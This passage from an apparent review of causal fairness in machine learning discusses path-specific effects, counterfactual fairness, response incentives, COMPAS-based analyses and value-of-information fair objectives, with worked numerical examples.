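One way to avoid the shift is to leave training unconstrained and correct the predictions afterwards. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, fit a causal model that includes A, infer each person's noise terms from their data, and recompute the prediction with A set to the baseline only along the unfair arrows. They object that Nabi and Shpitser's averaging discards information about individuals, which their own correction keeps. In the degrees example, the fitted model attributes the two points to sex and none to degree, so with men as the baseline everybody scores 6 and the bias does not move to the degrees. Ashurst and colleagues think such methods might still carry some risk, and the correction depends on the model having correctly separated the effect of sex from that of degree.

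Grabowicz and colleagues criticise the choice of baseline as arbitrary. They also train with the attribute included, but then average the model's output over the attribute's distribution in the population, which gives 5 for everybody. Against the human scores, this prediction has a squared error of 1, compared with 2 for a prediction of 6. They show that in linear models their version is always at least as accurate as Chiappa and Gillam's. An earlier paper, *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019), explains that the attribute has to be present during training because a model without it can use other variables as surrogates.

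The other approach is to constrain the permitted paths too. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, require a predictor to have no effect along the forbidden paths and, along each permitted path, the same average effect as in the labels. The second requirement is meant to prevent amplification along permitted paths, and it rules out both middle rows of the table. They measure the indirect effect with the direct input set to the comparison group instead of the baseline, so the direct and indirect effects account for the whole gap, and the constrained predictor's 1.06 counts as an effect through degree. In the degrees example, their rule gives everyone a score of 5.

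Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, extend this idea to continuous attributes such as age by replacing differences between groups with derivatives. They also observed the shift in trained networks. In their simulated data, the label had a coefficient of −1 on the protected attribute and 1 on each of two permitted variables correlated with that attribute. When they penalised only the direct effect, it went from −1 to 0, and both permitted coefficients fell from about 1 to about 0.5. (Exact least squares on their equations gives 0.4 and 0.8, so the coefficients fell as expected, but not by the expected amounts.) The permitted effects shrank here because the suppressed effect had the opposite sign. Adding a penalty for changes in the permitted coefficients prevented most of this shrinkage but reduced accuracy somewhat.

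That remedy is not always available. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can ignore the attribute and also match a permitted variable's direct effect on the label only if the attribute and the variable do not interact in the label's mean. For example, a predictor that ignores sex must treat a maths degree the same way for men and women. If the reviewers gave men two extra points for the degree and women none, no such predictor could match the degree's effect for both groups, and the developer would have to decide which requirement to relax.

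### Objections

Measuring path-specific effects requires much stronger assumptions than measuring ITV. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of the data is not enough, in general, to determine whether A influences an optimal predictor along paths that avoid the resolving variables, because two different causal graphs can produce the same distribution. An analyst therefore has to assume a graph, and sometimes the exact functions relating its variables.

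Even with a correct graph, researchers may not be able to calculate the effect along a particular path. If an unrecorded trait, such as ambition, influenced both the choice of degree and the reviewers' scores, researchers could not separate the degree's effect from the trait's using the data. Nabi and Shpitser list three responses. Researchers can measure the missing variable or a good substitute for it, calculate bounds on the effect, or estimate the combined effect of a larger set of paths. The combined effect is an upper limit on the effect of interest only if the effects along those paths all have the same sign. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes calculable, which they call "redefining success".

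The problem is less severe for the prediction than for the label. Developers can feed any combination of inputs to the model and record its output, so they need no assumptions about the arrows into Ŷ. The uncertainty is in how A influences the features and how the features influence the label. Computing PSIE requires knowing both, so an auditor who doubts the causal model of the labels has little reason to trust a small PSIE.

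A deeper objection is that A may not be a separable property, one that could change while the rest of a person's situation stayed the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes this objection about race. Ashurst and colleagues cite her work and acknowledge that defining group membership is full of practical and ethical difficulties. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) refers to related work by Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann on what constitutes sex as a sensitive attribute. If certain kinds of schooling, work and treatment by others are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, they are not effects of sex. An arrow from sex to degree then misdescribes the relationship, and "the same applicant, but male along one path" has no clear meaning.

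Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualise and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial, so they propose intervening on proxies instead. For example, researchers have sent employers identical résumés under different names, and a name is something definite to change. Nabi and Shpitser add that the law already reasons in this way, since a US appeals court described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else been equal. Neither reply fully meets the objection, because a name is only one part of what an employer responds to, and a court can ask a question that has no precise answer.

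The objection has less force against the degrees example than against the general definition. The example's PSIE of 0.72 is the 1.2-point difference between the predictor's scores for the two degrees, multiplied by the 60-percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women who study maths. It is easy to imagine intervening on a degree, and the difference in shares can be found by counting. Someone who rejects interventions on sex can still say that the predictor penalises statistics, that the reviewers do not, and that most of the people penalised are women. This works because only one feature lies on the path. When the path has several features that influence one another, as in the construction example, the calculation requires the disputed intervention.

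Plečko and Bareinboim cite a result from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that, for a decision policy satisfying a causal fairness constraint, there is almost always another policy with the same group gap and higher utility. This is a serious objection to constraining paths only as a means of reducing the gap. The objection is weaker if the forbidden path is wrong in itself, or if the labels used to measure utility contain the bias. For example, a score of 5 for everybody has the largest squared error in the table when measured against the reviewers' scores, but no error when measured against what the degrees are worth.

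## Analysing a training setup compared with auditing a trained model

An audit can show that a résumé-scoring model marks down statistics graduates, but not whether a retrained version would do the same. Analysing the training setup means working out what every optimal predictor would have to do, given the causal structure of the data, the features and the loss. Carey and colleagues see this as the virtue of studying incentives, because one can assess a whole training regime instead of individual trained models.

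An audit that measures ITV needs the model's outputs. A setup analysis does not, but it needs a causal graph, and the graph alone can only rule incentives out. Audits that use causal measures also need a graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) point out that these audits usually rely on a single graph, which is rarely known with certainty. They use domain knowledge to constrain a causal discovery algorithm, run it on many resamples of the data, and report bounds on the fairness measure across the plausible graphs.

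A finding about the training setup does not imply the same finding about the trained model, or vice versa. A fitted model can widen a gap that training does not reward, and a model too crude to use the relevant feature can lack a gap that training rewards.

### Counterfactual fairness and response incentives

The criterion that connects the two approaches most directly is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced. A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute would not change the distribution of their prediction. In symbols,

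P(Ŷ_a′ = y | F = f, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | F = f, A = a)

for every output y, every alternative value a′, and every combination of features f and group a that occurs. Ŷ_a′ is the prediction the person would get if an intervention set A to a′. To compute it, one infers what the person's features and group reveal about the noise, sets A to a′, and recomputes everything downstream, including the features.

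In the Berkeley model, for example, the optimal predictor under zero-one loss predicts admission for every science applicant. A man applies to the sciences if his inclination number n₂ is below 0.7, and a woman if hers is below 0.5. Of the men who applied to the sciences, only 5/7 (about 71%) would have done so as women. A male science applicant is certain to get a favourable prediction, but would have had only a 71% chance as a woman, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

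Counterfactual fairness does not compare predictions with labels, so a perfect predictor is counterfactually unfair if A influences the label, even though its ITV is zero.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute A does not influence. Those variables may include causes of A. If A is a person's race and the mother's race is one of its causes, a predictor could use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mother's race should then be protected too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) treats the choice of protected attributes as a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. An incentive analysis depends on the same choice, since it covers only the listed attributes.

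A response incentive is a property of the training setup. A predictor responds to a variable X if some intervention on X changes the predictor's output for some setting of the noise. X has a response incentive if every optimal predictor responds to it. Everitt and colleagues state as a theorem that there is a response incentive on A exactly when no optimal predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to A.

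If A has no response incentive, some optimal predictor never changes its output when A changes, and that predictor is counterfactually fair. The converse, that A has no response incentive if some optimal predictor is counterfactually fair, is harder to prove because predictors can be random. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and outputs "pass" on heads for men and on tails for women. Changing someone's sex reverses the output for any given toss, but the chance of a pass stays at one half, so the predictor is fair even though it responds to sex. Everitt and colleagues replace such a predictor with a deterministic one, which lists the outputs the original might give and always picks the first in some fixed order. Each of those outputs must be optimal, or the original would not have been, so the replacement is optimal too. They then argue that fairness keeps the list the same when A changes,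 so the replacement does not respond to A.

That last step relies on the unstated assumption that A can take any of its values whatever its causes are. Suppose everybody born in a country is a citizen and nobody born abroad is. Half of all job applicants are suitable, and the only feature is a record that shows whether an applicant is suitable, but it is blank for people who were born abroad and lack citizenship. For a blank record, a coin toss is an optimal guess under zero-one loss. If the same person had citizenship, their record would be visible and would be favourable half the time, so this predictor is counterfactually fair. But every optimal predictor responds to citizenship, because no guess from a blank record can always match what the record would have shown. The exception disappears if even a few people born abroad are citizens. If those with favourable records lost their citizenship,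 their prediction would change from a certain "suitable" to a coin toss, so the predictor would no longer be counterfactually fair. The theorem holds for attributes that nothing else in the graph determines.

To apply the graphical test, one deletes the arrows into Ŷ from all nonrequisite features, then looks for a directed path from A to Ŷ. The graph allows a response incentive on A exactly when such a path remains.

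### Grade prediction with and without the high school

In the earlier grade-prediction example, the features are gender and high school. Race and gender both have directed paths to the prediction, so a predictor could be counterfactually unfair with respect to either. But the test deletes the arrow from gender because it is nonrequisite and leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so only race can have a response incentive.

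This example shows what happens when the university changes the features. Suppose 80% of one racial group and 30% of another, equally large group attend a school where 70% of pupils go on to get high grades. The remaining pupils in both groups attend a school where 40% do. Then 64% of the first group and 49% of the second get high grades, a gap of 0.15. Gender is available in every row of the table but never affects the optimal prediction.

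| Features besides gender | Optimal predictions under squared error | Expected loss | Gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.70 or 0.40, by school | 0.2235 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.565 for everybody | 0.2458 | 0 |
| Race | 0.64 or 0.49, by race | 0.2402 | 0.15 |
| High school and race | 0.70 or 0.40, by school | 0.2235 | 0.15 |

When the model receives the high school as an input, race has no value of information, because adding it does not reduce the loss. Every optimal predictor still responds to race, since a different race could have meant a different school. Without the high school, the optimal predictor gives everyone the same output, so it cannot respond to race. Race then has value of information, because adding it as an input would lower the loss by 0.0056.

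The value of that missing information matters if the university later adds features. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can infer a sensitive attribute from unforeseen correlations with its inputs. For example, a home address could be useful to this model only because it reveals something about race. If race influences where people live, adding the address would restore the response incentive.

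Carey and colleagues discuss a proposal to combine the two tests, so that a setup counts as having an incentive for unfairness only if A has both a response incentive and value of information. The combined test would find no such incentive for the grade predictor that uses high school. This makes some sense under squared error, because a predictor that would not predict better with race as an input adds nothing to the racial gap in grades. But under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor outputs "high" for everyone from the first school and "low" for everyone from the second. The gap grows from 0.15 to 0.5, although race still has no value of information. The combined test is therefore a poor guide when the loss or a threshold forces all-or-nothing predictions.

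Nor does the absence of a response incentive rule out an added gap, as the earlier ADHD example showed.

### Zhang and Bareinboim's account of equalised odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) give the closest causal analysis of an existing predictor. They start from equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, and ask which causal mechanisms produce a violation. Their main example is the COMPAS risk tool. In their graph, race influences prior convictions, both influence reoffending, and race is also associated with demographic variables such as age.

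Consider a white defendant who does not reoffend. Zhang and Bareinboim define three parts of the difference in false positive rates:

- The direct part is the change in his prediction if the classifier received "Black" as his race, with his convictions and demographics unchanged.
- The indirect part is the change if he had the convictions he would have had as a Black defendant who did not reoffend, with everything else unchanged.
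- The spurious part is the difference that would remain between white and Black defendants who do not reoffend if both groups were white, which reflects variables like age that race does not cause.

They prove that the total difference equals the direct part for a change from white to Black, minus the indirect and spurious parts for the reverse change. This holds for any classifier and any functions in the causal model.

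Measuring only the total difference can hide direct discrimination. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, an unconstrained classifier had a total difference of −0.476 and a direct part of 0.381. A second classifier, trained with a limit on the total, was just as accurate (90.4%) and halved the total to −0.238, but its direct part rose to 0.620. The limit had reduced the total by adding direct discrimination in the opposite direction. A classifier with limits on all three parts had the same total, a direct part of 0.191 and an accuracy of 90.1%.

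On the COMPAS data, the direct part could not be estimated for a classifier that uses prior convictions, because convictions also influence reoffending, which the analysis holds fixed. When convictions were dropped, the size of the direct part was 0.066 without a constraint and 0.015 with a constraint on the total. Constraining the direct part itself reduced it to 0.001. Accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained classifier that used convictions.

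These measures describe a classifier without explaining why training produced it. Zhang and Bareinboim's thought experiment illustrates this. Race, prior convictions and a demographic variable are always equal, either all 0 or all 1. One classifier copies race, another convictions, and a third the demographic variable. The difference in false positive rates is 1 for each, but it is entirely direct for the first, indirect for the second and spurious for the third.

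Because the three classifiers give every defendant the same output, they have the same loss. If one is optimal, so are the others, including the one that copies the demographic variable and does not respond to race. So training creates no incentive to respond to race, even though an audit of the first classifier would correctly find direct discrimination. The developer could switch to another of the three without losing accuracy, but every defendant would get the same prediction as before. In the earlier degrees example, by contrast, only one predictor is optimal when the model receives sex as an input, and it gives men two points more than women. Removing that direct effect necessarily reduces accuracy, measured against the reviewers' scores.

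Ashurst and colleagues credit Zhang and Bareinboim with the first thorough account of the causal connection between labels and predictions, and add an analysis of the training process. They ask what optimal predictors must do, which lets them separate effects that training rewards from effects that one classifier happens to have.

### Group differences that optimal predictors show

Many audits are disaggregated evaluations, which compare a model's accuracy or error rates across groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups when the groups' data differ, although people usually treat differences in performance as evidence of unfairness.

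The grade predictor under zero-one loss is a simple case. It is right for 68% of the first racial group and 63% of the second. It correctly predicts high grades for 87.5% of the students who get them in the first group, but only 43% in the second. No predictor that uses the school could be more accurate for either group, even if it also used race.

Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ and derive which fairness criteria an optimal predictor satisfies in each. The table shows their results for scores from a predictor that does not receive group membership as an input. The last column follows from the ITV results in earlier sections.

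| Kind of shift | What differs between groups | Sufficiency | Separation | ITV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature value is | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Zero |
| Outcome shift | How the label depends on the features | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Zero or negative |
| Label shift | How common each label is | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Zero or negative |
| Presentation shift | How the label shows itself in the features | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Zero or positive |

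Under covariate shift, group gives no information about the label beyond what the features give, so the mean prediction in each group equals the mean label. Under outcome shift, the features have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too, and there is no gap between groups. Label shift guarantees separation, which rules out positive ITV for yes-or-no labels. Under presentation shift, the labels have no gap, so any gap in the predictions is added, as in the music course example.

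Rounding the scores to yes-or-no predictions changes the last column only for covariate shift, where ITV can then be positive, as in the hiring test. If the predictor receives the group as an input, its scores have an ITV of zero and satisfy sufficiency in all four cases, but separation is no longer guaranteed in any of them. When several kinds of shift occur together, a predictor that doesn't receive the group can have a positive or negative ITV.

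An audit can therefore find unequal error rates where training rewards no added gap. A predictor can also understate a real difference while its error rates are equal, as in the label-shift example from the section on loss functions. The disease in that example was twice as common in women. The model that was not given sex as an input had the same error rates for men and women, among both the ill and the healthy, but it understated women's risk.

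Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled evaluations alongside the usual comparisons. To control for school in the grade example, an auditor reweights the whole population so that its mix of schools matches the second group's. Accuracy in the reweighted population is 63%, the same as in the second group, so the mix of schools explains the difference in accuracy. When the model does not use group membership, the controlled evaluation also tests whether the label is independent of the group given the features, without needing a causal graph. If the label is independent, training on squared error gives no incentive to add a gap.

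The test cannot show whether the model predicts well. A rule that swapped the two predictions would be right for 32% of the first group and 37% of the second, and controlling for school would explain the difference in accuracy just as well. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate errors due to poor fit from errors that an optimal predictor would still make.

The paper's simulations, which used 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases per setting, generally matched the theory. In California census data, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of who earns more than $50,000. It is therefore more plausible that cross-entropy creates an incentive to add a racial gap in the insurance task than in the income task.

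The data may also misrepresent the people on whom the model will be used. If ill women are less likely than ill men to appear in a hospital's records, the best predictor for those records will understate women's risk in the wider population. An audit on the same records would not reveal this error, and neither would a setup analysis whose graph left out how people came to be recorded.

### Explaining an observed increase in the gap

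Suppose an audit on fresh data finds a positive ITV too large to be sampling error. Training may reward a positive ITV, the model may be an arbitrary choice among equally good predictors, or it may be suboptimal. The following steps help distinguish these explanations.

1. Compute ITV for the scores as well as for the final decisions. If only the decisions have a positive ITV, the threshold is responsible, and the relevant loss for the next steps is zero-one loss, whatever loss the model trained on.
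2. Use the graph and the loss to try to exclude an incentive. If the model receives A and trains on squared error, for example, its scores should have an ITV of zero. No other predictor ties with the optimum under squared error, so a positive ITV in the scores means that the model has not reached it.
3. Train on more data and with more flexible models. If the loss on fresh data falls and ITV disappears with it, the original model was too far from the optimum.
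4. Once the loss stops falling, search the models whose loss is close to the lowest for the one with the smallest ITV. If even that model has a positive ITV, training rewards the gap. If some model has an ITV of zero or less, the observed gap was an arbitrary choice.

The census results illustrate a check for the third step. A single model that takes group membership as an input has the same optimal predictions as a set of separate models, one for each group. If the two approaches give different predictions, at least one is not optimal. For people in the "other" racial category, Pfohl and colleagues found that separate models corrected a violation of sufficiency in income prediction, but adding race as a feature did not. They suggest that the shared model fitted this group badly because the data contained relatively few of its members.

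*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) gives a method for the fourth step. The method minimises the size of a group disparity over all models whose loss stays below a chosen limit. The label gap is fixed, so minimising the size of the gap in predictions also minimises ITV. The paper connects this search to the legal defence of business necessity, because a regulator may want to know whether an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity exists.

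Such a search can cover models that differ widely in their predictions. According to *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025), two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of cases. A Rashomon set is the set of models with nearly the lowest loss. The paper computes the range of unfairness within this set for linear models and decision diagrams, using zero-one loss directly. The result of a search can also depend on the model class. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), no linear model was accurate enough to qualify on two of the three datasets, so a search limited to linear models would have found nothing on those two.

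Deciding how close to the lowest loss is close enough is harder. In the hiring test, the only optimal predictor under zero-one loss is right 51% of the time and has a gap of 0.6. Predictors that randomise can reduce the gap in proportion to the accuracy they lose, so one that is right 50.5% of the time can have a gap of 0.3. A search that allowed a full percentage point of lost accuracy would include the rule that passes everybody, and the analyst would wrongly classify the gap as an arbitrary choice. Reporting the smallest ITV at several levels of lost accuracy is more informative. It also shows how strong an incentive is, which, as Everitt and colleagues note, the graph cannot show.

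Each explanation calls for a different change:

| Explanation | Changes that address it |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the gap | Different features, or a loss such as squared error with no threshold afterwards |
| Arbitrary choice among optimal predictors | Choosing the equally accurate model with the smallest gap, or a loss with only one best output |
| Failure to reach the optimum | More data, or a model class that can represent the optimum |

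More data does not remove the gap when the gap lowers the training loss. In the music course, a model trained on squared error without access to sex would approach an ITV of 0.04 as its training set grew. More data also does not break a tie between models with equally low loss, although the chosen model may change from one training run to the next.

How a model fails determines whether it needs more data or a different model class. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) breaks down the difference between groups' average losses into differences in variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from chance features of the training sample, and more data reduces it. Bias is a systematic departure from the best prediction, and a better model class can reduce it. Noise is the loss that even an optimal predictor has. If noise differs between groups, a developer can equalise their losses only by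 measuring more variables or making predictions worse for someone.

This decomposition applies to errors, not average predictions, so it does not directly split ITV. In the hiring test under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor is right 51% of the time for both men and women, so noise does not differ between the groups, but ITV is 0.588. An auditor who compared only the two groups' losses would not detect this.

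## Changing the objective so that inferring the attribute does not pay

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2025), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, propose judging the objective itself, whereas the remedies considered so far change the features, choose among standard losses or constrain the predictor. They call an objective unfair if it would reward using the protected attribute even when everything that ought to matter was already known, and they recommend replacing such an objective before looking for the best predictor.

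One of their examples shows why a constraint on decisions may not be enough. A university's utility function rewards admitting members of one group and penalises admitting members of the other, whatever their ability. Both groups have the same average ability, but ability varies less in the favoured group. Equalised odds, with ability as the label, requires the university to treat equally able applicants alike. The best policy under this constraint admits applicants of near-average ability and rejects everyone else, including the most able, because an average applicant is more likely to belong to the favoured group.

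### Value-of-information fairness

The criterion starts from a set of essential features, which are features it would be legitimate to use even if they turned out to be strongly correlated with the protected attribute A. Whoever applies the criterion has to choose these features, which cannot include A itself or anything the decision affects. A utility function is value-of-information fair relative to the chosen features if A has no value of information once they are known.

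The essential features need not be available at decision time. If the test used only the available inputs, it could miss an unfair objective. For example, if applicants' first names reveal their sex perfectly, sex has no value of information given the names, however biased the objective is. Such a test could also reject a predictor for using A to correct a biased input, which may be the right thing to do.

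An analyst applies the criterion by redrawing the graph so that the essential features are the decision's only parents, then checking whether those features d-separate A from U. If they do, the utility is fair whatever the model's numerical values are. A utility that depends only on the decision and the essential features therefore always passes. If the features do not d-separate A from U, the graph alone does not determine whether the utility is fair, but the analyst can compare the utility achievable with and without A, given data on the essential features.

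Once the objective is fair, Jørgensen and colleagues recommend the best policy that uses the available inputs, with no further constraints except that each input the policy uses must have value of information given the others it uses. This condition excludes arbitrary discrimination between tied options, as in the first section's coin-toss example.

### Predicting parental leave

Suppose an employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which equals the quality of an employee's work, Q, multiplied by their hours, W. Parental leave reduces hours, and EU law forbids treating workers less favourably for taking it. Leave is the protected attribute, and Q is the only essential feature. The employer will not observe Q or W until after hiring, so it must decide from the application alone.

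Suppose one applicant would satisfy 1.1 customers an hour but take leave and work only 1,200 hours, while another would satisfy 1.0 an hour and work 1,600 hours. The employer can hire only one of them. The first would satisfy 1,320 customers and the second 1,600. Even an employer who knew the quality of their work would therefore gain from knowing who will take leave, so the utility is unfair relative to Q. A model trained on this utility has an incentive to use the age and gender in the application to predict who will take leave. This would not violate counterfactual fairness, because in this example taking leave has no causal effect on the application.

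Jørgensen and colleagues replace W with W − E(W | leave), the employee's hours minus the average for people with the same leave status. This makes the utility fair, but if hours depend only on leave and independent chance, the adjusted hours average zero for every applicant, so expected utility is no higher for applicants who do better work. Adding back the average hours of all employees solves this problem. If half of them take leave, that average is 1,400, and the expected utilities of the two applicants become 1,540 and 1,400. Both versions meet the criterion, as does a constant utility function.

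### Correcting a biased grade

In the next example, the right policy has to use the protected attribute. A university admits students on the basis of a grade, G, that is biased by group. Let M be ability, with a mean of zero, and let A be 1 or −1. The grade is

G = M + αA

The utility is M for each applicant admitted and zero for each rejected. It depends only on ability and the decision, so it is fair relative to ability. The best policy that uses both the grade and A admits applicants with G − αA ≥ 0, which removes the bias exactly. If α is 0.5 and ability has a standard normal distribution, this policy admits half of each group. A university that saw only the grade would do best to admit everyone with a grade of at least zero, which would admit 69% of one group and 31% of the other.

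The graph, A → G ← M → U, has the same causal structure as the music test. The loss in the music test is also fair relative to aptitude, because sex gives no further information about the final result once aptitude is known. Yet Ashurst and colleagues found an ITV of 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the loss, when the predictor did not receive the student's sex. The corresponding grade policy, which uses G alone, meets the definition of a value-of-information fair policy, but Jørgensen and colleagues call it unacceptable and suggest collecting better data.

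Value-of-information fairness is meant to rule out unfair objectives, but it does not by itself guarantee zero ITV. In the hiring test from the section on measurement, knowing gender does not reduce zero-one loss once the degree is known, so that objective is fair relative to the degree, yet the predictor's ITV is still 0.588. The résumé model that receives sex and reproduces the reviewers' bias has an ITV of zero, but its objective is unfair relative to the degree. The theorem about added gaps under squared error concerns the value of A relative to the features the predictor receives, whereas value-of-information fairness concerns the value of A relative to the features that ought to matter.

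Even with a fair objective and access to A, decisions can add a gap between groups. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a university admitting students from two groups that have the same distribution of ability, but one group's grades are noisier. The university gains from admitting a student only if their ability is more than one standard deviation above the mean, which is true of 16% of each group. Because a high grade is weaker evidence of ability when grades are noisier, the best policy requires a grade of 3 from the group with noisier grades and 2 from the other. It therefore admits about 4.2% of the group with noisier grades and 7.9% of the other.

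Jørgensen and colleagues find the alternatives no better. Counterfactual fairness would require the university to ignore the grades, and since the average applicant is not worth admitting, its best option would then be to admit nobody. Equal admission rates would mean rejecting promising applicants from one group or admitting unpromising ones from the other. Adding random noise to the more reliable grades would achieve equalised odds, but it would harm one group without helping the other.

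### Finding a replacement objective

Many fair utility functions may be available, so Jørgensen and colleagues suggest choosing the one closest to the original. They measure distance by the expected squared difference between the two utilities, under the policy that makes this difference largest.

They apply this to the hiring of medical staff. The original utility is a performance score that combines the recovery rate of an employee's patients, R, with a rating by colleagues, C, who favour one group. Only R is essential. In one simulation, the original utility for each person hired is 6R + 5C, and the closest fair utility with the same linear form is

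7.48R + 5C − 15A

where A is again 1 or −1. The last term cancels the colleagues' bias. Jørgensen and colleagues recovered these weights almost exactly, on average, from 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 applicants each. The estimation has to allow for the fact that an employer observes R and C only for the people it hires.

The increase in the weight on R, from 6 to 7.48, partly replaces the advantage that the last term removes, because the favoured group also has better recovery rates in the simulation. The paper's equations imply a gap of 126 points between the groups' average scores under the original utility. Subtracting 15A and leaving the other weights alone would reduce this gap to 96, but the closest fair utility reduces it only to about 120. As with the constraints on causal paths discussed earlier, most of the suppressed effect returns through a permitted variable. The criterion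 does not rule this out because it allows any weight on an essential feature.

### A simulated admissions policy

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate a mathematics department that admits half of 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belong to a disadvantaged minority. The department knows each applicant's group, test score and résumé score, and its original utility is the number of admitted students who graduate.

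If graduation is the essential feature, this utility is fair by definition. But without the résumé scores, the best policy would require a higher test score from minority applicants than from majority applicants. Jørgensen and colleagues consider that incentive unfair, so they make the test score the essential feature instead. The original utility then no longer counts as fair, because group membership helps predict graduation among applicants with the same test score.

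The corrected utility subtracts 0.070 for each majority student admitted, the amount at which group no longer has value of information once the test score is known. The table compares the best policies under the original and corrected utilities when the department uses all three inputs.

| | Original utility | Modified utility | Change | Average change in 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 | −97 | −76 |
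| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 | +2,057 | +2,089 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 | +394 | +426 |

The change reduces the total number of graduates only slightly because it affects only applicants near the cut-off. Of the additional minority students, 19% graduate, compared with 24% of the majority students they displace.

The modified policy also adds much less to the group gap. We can calculate from the simulation's equations that about 35% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants would graduate if admitted, a gap of 15 percentage points. The original policy admits 58% of majority applicants and 33% of minority applicants, while the modified policy admits 55% and 39%. If we treat admission as a prediction of graduation, ITV falls from about 0.11 to 0.01. The criterion does not require this reduction, and a different essential feature would have led to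 a different penalty.

A university could choose a penalty according to how much it values diversity. In Jørgensen and colleagues' approach, the criterion determines the amount, which they see as an advantage. However, the university still exercises discretion when it chooses the essential feature.

### The COMPAS experiment

Jørgensen and colleagues run a test on real data, using ProPublica's records of defendants scored by COMPAS, restricted to African-American and Caucasian defendants. They train a model to predict the probability of reoffending within two years from age, sex, race, number of prior offences, charge degree (misdemeanour or felony) and the COMPAS score. The original loss is the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The only essential feature is charge degree.

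The Brier score is not fair relative to charge degree, because a model given race as well as charge degree made better predictions on held-out data (p = 0.003). Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ times the predicted risk for each African-American defendant, and choose λ to minimise the value of race once charge degree is known. λ averaged 0.27 over 20 random splits of the data.

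| Average over 20 splits | Original loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, African-American defendants | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Predicted risk, Caucasian defendants | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.215 |

A model that gave everyone the same prediction had a Brier score of 0.250, so the modified model kept most of its predictive accuracy. If a defendant's true probability of reoffending is p, the prediction that minimises the modified loss is p − λ/2, as long as this is not below zero. The new objective therefore lowers the predicted risk of nearly every African-American defendant by about 13 percentage points, whatever their record.

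The original model receives race as an input and is trained on squared error, so its average prediction for each group should be close to that group's recorded rate. This implies a gap of about 0.13 in the labels and an ITV of roughly −0.12 for the modified model. Whether this change is desirable depends on whether the records exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups, and the experiment provides no evidence on that.

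### Who decides what is essential?

Any ordinary training loss passes the test if the label counts as essential, because the loss depends only on the label and the prediction. If Jørgensen and colleagues had chosen reoffending as the essential feature in the COMPAS experiment, the Brier score would have needed no correction. They acknowledge that this choice requires domain knowledge and ethical intuition, and point out that path-specific methods also require someone to decide which paths are unfair.

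People agree about some of these choices. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 196 American online workers whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. Of these workers, 95% accepted the use of current charges, which supports treating charge degree as essential. But 94% also accepted the defendant's own criminal history, which the experiment did not treat as essential. Adding it would probably reduce the penalty, since prior offences are likely to account for part of the racial difference in recorded reoffending. The survey had no question about whether a feature would remain fair to use if it were strongly correlated with race, so it is only indirect evidence about what is essential.

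Respondents largely agreed on only those two kinds of information. For example, 46% considered it fair to use questions about personality and 44% considered it unfair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could still predict 88% of the judgements with a single model, based on how each respondent rated the information's relevance, reliability and other properties. Respondents seemed to reason alike but to disagree about matters such as whether a feature causes reoffending, so better evidence might settle some disputes over essential features.

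A harder problem is that Jørgensen and colleagues treat human intuition as the final judge of a fairness criterion. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises the same difficulty for the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone must first decide which similarities are relevant, and people's judgements may share systematic biases that do not average out in a larger group. Fleisher recommends also comparing groups statistically, which can reveal biases that are invisible in individual cases. For a value-of-information fair objective, ITV could be one such comparison.

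Jørgensen and colleagues reply that their criterion is necessary but not sufficient for fairness. They also say they know of no case in which it recommends an intuitively unfair policy while an existing criterion finds an intuitively fair one. This is a reasonable defence against rival criteria, but it depends on intuitions about fairness and on the cases they have considered.

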